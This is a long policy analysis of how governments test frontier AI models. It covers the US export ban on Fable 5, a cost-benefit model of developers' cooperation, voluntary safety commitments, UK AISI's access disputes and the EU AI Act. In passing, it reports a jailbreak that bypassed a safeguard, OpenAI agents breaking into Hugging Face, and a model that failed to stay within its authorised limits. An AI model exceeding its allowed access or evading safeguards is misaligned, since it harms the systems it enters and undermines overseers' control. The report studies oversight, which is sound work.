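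In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list run by the Commerce Department. Bernstein's case continued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules again before it ruled. The case ended a few years later on a technicality, without a final ruling from an appeals court.

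Bernstein's victory gives AI companies less help than they might hope, because the court withdrew the most favourable opinion and the facts were different. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, which other programmers could read and discuss. Few people could learn anything by reading a model's weights, and Rozenshtein argues that courts should not automatically treat their distribution as speech. Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights, so a speech claim over Fable 5 would have to concern the model's answers or customers' right to receive them. Legion's suit made no First Amendment argument.

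How the two disputes ended may be a better guide. In both, the government relaxed its restrictions before the courts settled how far its power extended. People who wanted to use the technology were able to, but the next company to receive an order had no final judgment to rely on.

### Improvised licensing or a quick settlement

Critics see the two cases as licensing without a licensing law. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government can legitimately recall a dangerous model, but he called its approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Different parts of the government intervened in each case, and Gold reports that companies were confused about who was in charge.

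Export controls were poorly suited to the problem, even if the danger was real. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that officials normally enforce them by tracking physical goods, while a cloud provider may have little more than a customer's email address. An American could also use Fable 5 legally and forward its answers abroad. The ban stopped everyone from misusing Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Otherwise, Anthropic could have kept the model running for Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. The ban also took the models away from people defending networks, as the think tank CEPA complained.

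Defenders can reply that the system dealt with a serious worry quickly. One export lawyer suggests in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if a jailbreak might give foreigners a cyber weapon, it is sensible to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, pointed to the two weeks it took to reach the partial settlement of 26 June. A new regulator might well have taken longer. Anthropic also strengthened a safeguard, both companies' models eventually reached the public, and Congress did not have to create an agency.

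This is a good argument for giving some part of government emergency powers, but it does little to support relying on voluntary testing, because testing did not produce the settlement. Amazon found the bypass after the official testers had finished. Anthropic reportedly refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, then withdrew the model when it faced penalties. The episode better supports the idea that existing agencies can use existing laws. But a law written for military exports let officials withdraw a model without giving reasons, and it might not survive a court challenge. Congress could allow equally fast action while requiring officials to give reasons and letting a judge review the decision soon afterwards.

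Both companies criticised what had happened to them but asked for different things. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the ban ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI objected to government control of access as a "long-term default" because it keeps useful tools from customers and cyber defenders. It wanted to work with the administration on a repeatable process under the June order.

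Both companies also had money at stake. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, had filed for a public share offering, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could deter investors. Equal rules would also keep rivals from selling freely while Anthropic's models were off the market. OpenAI was preparing its own share offering and was losing customers every week that access was restricted. A process under an executive order would probably constrain OpenAI less than a statute would. These interests don't make either company wrong. Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before he received Lutnick's letter.

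### Whether "voluntary" still describes the practice

Lutnick acted under export law, so he did not violate the June order's clause against compulsory licensing. But when announcing the end of the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

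As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a shared standard for the industry. No statute requires any of this, but Anthropic made the promises while it needed a licence, so they were not simply voluntary. Lutnick cited its commitment to work with the government on future releases in the letter that partly lifted the ban.

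Officials' influence over later launches, such as that of GPT-6 Astra, is harder to judge because the White House's testing framework is still secret. The public cannot check whether officials must approve such a launch or only receive notice of it.

AI developers can still refuse to give British testers access to their models. In September, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which concerned British officials (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). After what happened in June, Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse the same request from Washington.

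## Why companies take part, and what would make them stop

OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving American officials access to their models for almost two years before the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. They had ordinary reasons to take part. Testers may find a flaw before customers or criminals do, as UK AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, and officials can warn a company about threats that only intelligence agencies know of. Taking part may also improve a company's reputation, help it sell to the government and give Congress less reason to pass a stricter law. But the company also risks a delayed launch, a leak or an unwelcome finding.

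### The developer's calculation

A developer that cared only about money would take part when

F + T + G + P > D + L + U

The letters stand for the benefits and costs in the table. Each is an expected value, so a 5% chance of losing $1 billion counts as $50 million. The example is a model expected to earn $10 billion a year. The figures are invented, and for simplicity, lost sales count as lost profit.

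| Term | Invented assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F: expert findings | 5% chance of catching a flaw that would cost the company $4 billion | $200 million |
| T: threat information | Better protection for the company's own systems | $50 million |
| G: goodwill | Reputation and government contracts | $250 million |
| P: protection from stricter law | Refusing would make a law that costs the company $10 billion 2 percentage points more likely | $200 million |
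| D: delay | 30 days without sales | $822 million |
| L: leaks | 0.1% chance of a leak costing $20 billion | $20 million |
| U: unwelcome finding | 5% chance of an official objection costing $1 billion | $50 million |

The benefits come to $700 million and the costs to $892 million, so the company refuses to take part. Delay is by far the largest cost, at about $27 million a day. If testing delayed the launch by only 10 days, the costs would fall to $344 million and the company would take part. It would break even with a delay of about 23 days.

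This is why the industry cares so much about the length of a review. But giving the government 30 days of access need not delay a release by that long, because testers can work while the company finishes its own preparations. A developer that plans for testing early may lose almost no sales.

### When a rival skips the test

Suppose two companies face these figures with a 10-day delay. If only one submits its model, the other launches first and takes $500 million of business from it. The table shows what one of the two companies gains or loses.

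| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | +$356 million | −$144 million |
| **Company skips** | +$500 million | $0 |

The company makes more money by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it and gain nothing, although each would be $356 million better off if both tested. A rule requiring both companies to test solves this prisoner's dilemma, so a cautious developer has a commercial reason to want regulation.

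The dilemma depends on how easily customers switch. If the company that launched first took less than $356 million from its rival, both would do better to test. Long contracts or loyal users could therefore keep a voluntary system going, while close competition between similar products would make it harder to sustain.

### When a law becomes likely

In the first example, refusing made a costly law only slightly more likely. Suppose instead that Congress is close to passing one and that a prominent refusal would raise its chances by 10 percentage points. P is then worth $1 billion, and the benefits of testing total $1.5 billion. The company takes part even with a 30-day delay, and if the delay is 10 days, it takes part even if its rival skips testing.

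If the law were certain to pass, however, refusing would no longer affect its chances, and P would fall to zero. P would also be zero if Congress had ruled out legislation. The threat of legislation works best when a law is possible and companies believe their behaviour will affect whether it passes.

The United States was roughly in that position in early December 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January. Proposals include continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting, but the Associated Press expects these to be hard to pass. Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because states have been passing their own.

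### A company that already knows the answer

Testing helps a developer when it reveals a flaw the developer didn't know about. If the developer's own staff have already found the flaw, outside testing gives new information only to the government. Suppose F is therefore zero and there is a 50% chance of an official objection that would cost the company $3 billion. Even with a 10-day delay and no rival, the benefits are $500 million and the costs about $1.8 billion, so the company doesn't give the testers its model.

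The government might punish a refusal. Export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks in June, and a shutdown of that length would cost the company in this example about $500 million. The company would still not submit the model, even if it were certain that refusing would lead to such a shutdown.

Years of cooperation over less worrying models are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do with one it privately considered dangerous. F also includes only the losses the developer itself would bear. If criminals used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the damage. A law that made developers pay for more of this harm would give them a stronger reason to look for flaws.

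Executives also care about safety, and their staff may leave or speak out if the company behaves recklessly. These motives matter, but outsiders can't measure them, and a new chief executive may not share them.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, developed a general theory of this kind of cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move on to warnings, fines and finally loss of a licence if a firm keeps resisting. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. Firms cooperate at that stage partly because they know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

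Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government can let an industry regulate itself at first, and impose stricter rules if that fails. They called the middle option enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and a public body approves and enforces them. Their theory therefore supports voluntary schemes, provided that the government could credibly replace them.

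It also explains why a drastic penalty is not enough by itself. A firm may doubt that officials will shut down a popular product over a minor breach, so it may ignore the officials until the breach is serious. American AI policy has this problem. CAISI can try to persuade a developer, and in June the Commerce Department showed that it could make one withdraw a model, but there is no modest fine for withholding test results or giving testers too little time.

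Short and Toffel tested part of the theory in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Inspection seems to help more than coercing companies into a promise, which is a reason for caution about the promises Anthropic made while it needed an export licence.

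### How companies kept their earlier promises

AI companies made their first major set of promises to a government in 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight commitments on matters such as outside testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

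The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company scored zero on anything it had not documented publicly, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security, so low scores may reflect missing documentation rather than broken promises. Even a company with a high score might have done the same work without the promise.

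Wang and colleagues blame this uncertainty partly on the commitments themselves, which were vague and had no monitoring mechanism. Their results also give some support to voluntary testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which all have agreements with CAISI, were among the six highest scorers, all of which scored at least 60%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it also had much less time.

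At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. Eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a poor result, because publishing a framework is much easier than cancelling a product.

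The published safety frameworks are often too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's framework. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%.

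Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

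Their scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

Two releases in 2025 show how a company can avoid a promise by reclassifying a product. Signatories of the 2023 commitments had agreed to publish safety reports on significant new models. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one and said the release was "experimental", according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*. It published a report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier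 model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*.

Either explanation may be reasonable. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a full report on every minor release would waste effort. But in both cases the company decided whether its own promise applied, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

### A pledge withdrawn and a release shelved

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new safety policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul promise contained no such exception.

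This is the effect of rivals shown in the second table. A company that stops alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer, since others will build a similar model anyway. Anthropic can defend weakening its promise on those grounds, and announcing the change was more honest than leaving in place a promise it did not intend to honour. It is still bad news for anyone relying on voluntary restraint, because the company with the highest-scoring framework weakened a central promise when competition made it harder to keep.

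In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters relayed the news from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No law required OpenAI to do this, and it presumably gave up some revenue. The case counts against critics' claim that companies will always put a launch first.

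Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to shelve the improved version of GPT-6 Astra. The original was already on sale, so the decision probably cost the company much less than having no new product would have. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and another accident could have been ruinous. The company's own tests found the problem, so the case shows that a developer may act on bad news from its staff, but not that OpenAI would have done the same if government testers had objected and its own staff had disagreed.

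### The accord of September 2026

The next set of promises came on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had circulated a draft after discussing the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of some other companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

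Each signatory agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
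4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

Monitoring during training could catch problems that a test just before launch would miss. But none of the four layers gives government testers access to a model, so the accord does not replace the agreements with CAISI. The companies choose their own auditors, whose reports go to the board.

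The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they all adopted the same controls, no signatory could gain an advantage over another by skipping the work.

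But cooperation between competitors carries legal risks. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A statute that set the same duties for every company would avoid much of this risk.

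Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The record of self-regulation in AI is more mixed, but it gives little reason to expect companies to keep vague promises that nobody checks.

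### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson is a vice chair. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will also run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

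The task force met on 15 October, adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Stan counts the task force's 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which would give it until 12 February 2027 instead of 1 February.

The accord contained no timetable. The deadlines came from the signatories' meeting with the task force on 3 December: 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. According to CNA, each company should also announce a process for putting its controls in place by the December deadline, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January deadline to review its compliance.

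These dates make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. They are less useful for judging safety, because a company can meet the first deadline before the auditor has examined anything, and the second by writing weak standards.

A company that misses a date breaks no law. The White House announced no penalty, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The working group could press the company in private or criticise it publicly. Officials could also retaliate with export controls, as they did in June, but those have no obvious connection to a company's failure to have an auditor.

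The FTC might act if a company lied about what it had done. It can demand documents and executives' testimony in its current investigation of several AI companies. The commission has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could therefore face a deception case, though one that openly admitted it was late would probably be safe.

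The political damage could be greater. A company that missed either deadline would give supporters of compulsory audits a simple example of a broken promise, around the time Democrats take control of Congress. How much this worries the six companies depends on whether they think Congress can pass a law over Trump's objections.

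## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no more power over AI developers than CAISI does, but it has much more money, and governments under three prime ministers have supported it since 2023. It is therefore the best evidence of how much a government tester can achieve through voluntary agreements with developers when a small budget is not the main obstacle.

### Money, staff and a place in government

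In June 2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread this over four years, the increase alone would be £30 million a year, several times CAISI's whole budget, which was $10 million a year in November.

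The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so these facilities are probably most useful for testing open-weight models and for the institute's research on making AI safer.

Many of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. In June its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its chief scientist and its research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete had taken over as director by September.

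TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the institute's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their pay no longer depends on a launch, but they can still have ties to their former employers, as the White House reportedly worried when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI. The British government has accepted this risk. That is easier to do because the institute has no regulatory powers, so a former OpenAI manager who tests OpenAI's models cannot approve them for sale or fine a competitor.

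No statute protects the institute's position, and ministers have already moved it. In June it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 18 November its official page, AI Security Institute, listed it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Like CAISI's shift towards the White House, the move may give the institute more influence but make it depend more on one politician's interest in AI.

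The October budget also created a second body, the National Agentic Security Unit, which will get £40 million to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could do some of the supervision after release that testing doesn't cover. But its investigators will need companies' records, so they will face the same question about legal powers as the testers.

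### How the institute gets models and reports on them

The institute reports voluntary access to models before release and "privileged access" to developers' approaches to development, so it learns something about how the companies build models as well as what the models can do.

This access took time to develop. The companies' 2023 promises had no fixed terms, so it was hard to tell whether any company had broken them. In May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued that the British approach was failing to provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary access. It also called for the AI Security Institute to work with existing regulators on testing AI in particular settings, because the same model may be safe in one use and dangerous in another.

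Parliament did not create those powers, but access improved. The institute tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released them. Anthropic had never left the institute out of pre-release testing until September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This is a good record, given that companies can leave the arrangement at any time.

The institute publishes detailed results for named models, and it has also published an account of its accident in July and a broad report on trends in AI. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other researchers can build on its methods. Some of its work stays private. When ministers announced in October that it was evaluating the latest models, they named only one.

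The institute reports flaws directly to developers, as it did with the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. The commentator Oli Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute has no way to respond if a company ignores its advice. It could warn ministers, but they also have no power designed to stop a release.

Ministers do listen to the institute. In late November it wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about AI companies using their own models to build the next generation. It warned that this could lead to systems that improve themselves without people, and that signs of the process might appear only after it had begun. It also told him that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

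On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute's letter was made public at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyberattack a week earlier. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to alarm Burnham, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

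### Washington asks to test first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British testers access, although American testers had it. De Zoete explained the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Financial Times reported that British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

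A different explanation emerged three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

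The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a reasonable aim if a model is good at finding software flaws. The senior official who explained the aim to Politico added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

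That is hard to reconcile with the British having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American testers had gone first and left them enough time. Although the request only set which government tests first, a developer that gives American officials a model two weeks before launch, as the June order allows, may leave British officials with a few days or none. The White House could therefore end British testing before release without forbidding it.

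The request may not explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause, while Anthropic said only that the model was restricted to American organisations. The company had spent part of June under an export ban that covered every foreign national, and it may have restricted the model as a precaution before anyone asked.

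On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

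The next day Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This was weak evidence that the dispute had ended, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The results UK AISI published on 1 December for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were stronger evidence, because the institute had tested the model with the safeguards off, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help.

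Narayan was confident about access but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no comparable developer of its own. The institute lost access to at least one important model, although it had not offended the companies, run out of money or done poor work. Its chances of seeing others depended on a decision in Washington.

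A British law requiring access would have solved only part of this problem. If the US government legally forbade a company to share a model, as it did in June, the company would have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain. But the September request was informal, so a company that wanted to keep working with the British could have replied that British law required it to give access.

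### The law that ministers promised

The Labour government elected in 2024 originally planned to legislate. It agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own law, and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to give the institute a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This would have made the institute more permanent, but would not necessarily have let it demand models from developers, because the stated purpose was to strengthen its voluntary work with them.

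The government never introduced the bill, and by September 2026 its position had become much vaguer. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not promise a bill or rule one out.

Pressure for a law was growing in Parliament. On 14 September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, drawn from both Houses, had heard about sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. It found that British law deals mainly with organisations that use AI, although developers are often better placed to prevent harm.

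The committee's proposed law would ban some uses of AI and could require approval before high-risk systems are released, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). A single independent body would monitor risks, set codes of practice and punish breaches. UK AISI could not do this job just by testing more models. Ministers have excluded bias from its work, and many of the harms that concerned the committee come from ordinary software in prisons and offices, not from frontier models.

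Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object to the proposal because a single regulator for every sector might know too little about how hospitals or law firms use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Its evidence supports leaving privacy to the existing regulator. That reasoning does not extend to a model that can break into company networks, because no British regulator is responsible for deciding whether a developer may release one.

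In its response, the government declined to commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or even a statutory basis for UK AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government will keep the current framework under review. Ministers therefore retreated from the least controversial part of their earlier promise, which would have placed little burden on developers.

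Byrne's committee focused on the most capable models. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally UK AISI and government officials. The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each uses its own threshold for what is unsafe, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

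On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's "invaluable work", but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. It called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, block a release and suspend a service. Some of these powers would apply months before a model's launch, which is when the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

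The government is meanwhile seeking narrower powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament when the government proposed a new clause in October. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it becomes law, Britain could have compulsory testing without a dedicated AI act or a new regulator. The clause would be hard to enforce against a company with no British staff or customers, but the largest American developers have both.

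### Should the testers have the powers?

People who want a British regulator disagree about whether it should be UK AISI. The campaign group ControlAI proposes giving the institute authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Byrne's committee would have ministers decide what risks are acceptable, the institute provide technical evidence, and the new regulator enforce the rules.

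The main reason to separate testing from regulation is to keep developers candid with testers. A developer that shows testers an unfinished model may reveal a fault that a regulator would punish. If the testers could also fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to check every answer, and its engineers might stop mentioning their doubts. Testers need those engineers' help to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, so the power to issue fines could leave them with less useful information.

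But separating the two bodies keeps companies candid only if there are limits on what the institute tells the regulator. If it had to pass on everything, companies would be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might allow a company to release a model that the institute knew to be dangerous. A law could require the institute to report findings above a certain level of danger and let it keep the rest confidential. Companies would then know in advance which findings could lead to penalties.

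Recruitment is another reason to keep the bodies apart. AISI describes itself as a "startup in the government", which appeals to researchers who don't want to work on enforcement cases. A regulator would also need stricter rules about hiring from the companies it supervises. However, two public bodies would compete for the same few experts, and a regulator that couldn't hire them would have to trust the institute's judgment or the companies'. ControlAI's plan avoids this by putting legal powers where the experts already work.

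The institute can also act quickly because its findings have no legal force. It can change a test or publish a result without the notice and appeals that a company could expect before a regulator banned its product. Adding those procedures to every evaluation would slow the research. In an emergency, though, a separate regulator might lose days repeating the institute's tests before it felt able to defend an order in court.

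On balance, these arguments favour keeping the power to punish outside the institute. They are much weaker as arguments against giving its testers a legal right to examine models. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows that companies may withhold a model even from testers who cannot penalise them. A right of access would not require the institute to decide what is safe. Byrne's committee lists the lack of this right and the lack of power to halt a release as separate gaps.

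People also disagree about when to create a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need one for frontier AI, but notes that safety standards and the science behind them are still immature. One option is to give ministers interim powers and create the regulator in a later bill. The government could then act before settling every standard, but ministers would face more political pressure than an independent regulator when deciding whether to block a popular product.

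### Institutes in other countries

Japan and Singapore also had AI safety institutes by May 2024, and both joined an international network in which government testers develop common methods. Neither institute is a regulator. Japan's is part of a government-backed information technology agency, and Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. A university may find it easier than a ministry to recruit researchers and work with foreign colleagues, but it is further from the officials who would have to act on a warning.

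Both countries depend mostly on models built elsewhere, so they share Britain's problem with access. They also have less money to spend on testing. A network can help by letting one institute use another's methods and results. On 30 November Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Countries that accept his offer could avoid the cost of building a large institute. But if Washington again asked developers to hold models back from the British, those countries would also lose early information about those models.

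## Rules with legal force in the European Union, China and US states

The British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes can only ask developers for access to a model, but the European Union, China and several American states have passed laws that bind companies. The EU makes developers manage their models' risks and answer to a supervisor. China makes companies pass an official assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The states mostly make developers publish their safety plans and report serious accidents.

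### The EU supervises developers but does not license models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every such company must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. It must also prepare technical documentation and explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, though the Act exempts some open-source models from both of these duties.

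Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists what these developers must do:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
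- assess the risks and reduce them;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack.

A developer that publishes such a model's weights still has all these duties, and it gets no exemption from the documentation duties.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally before launch. It must also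 report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

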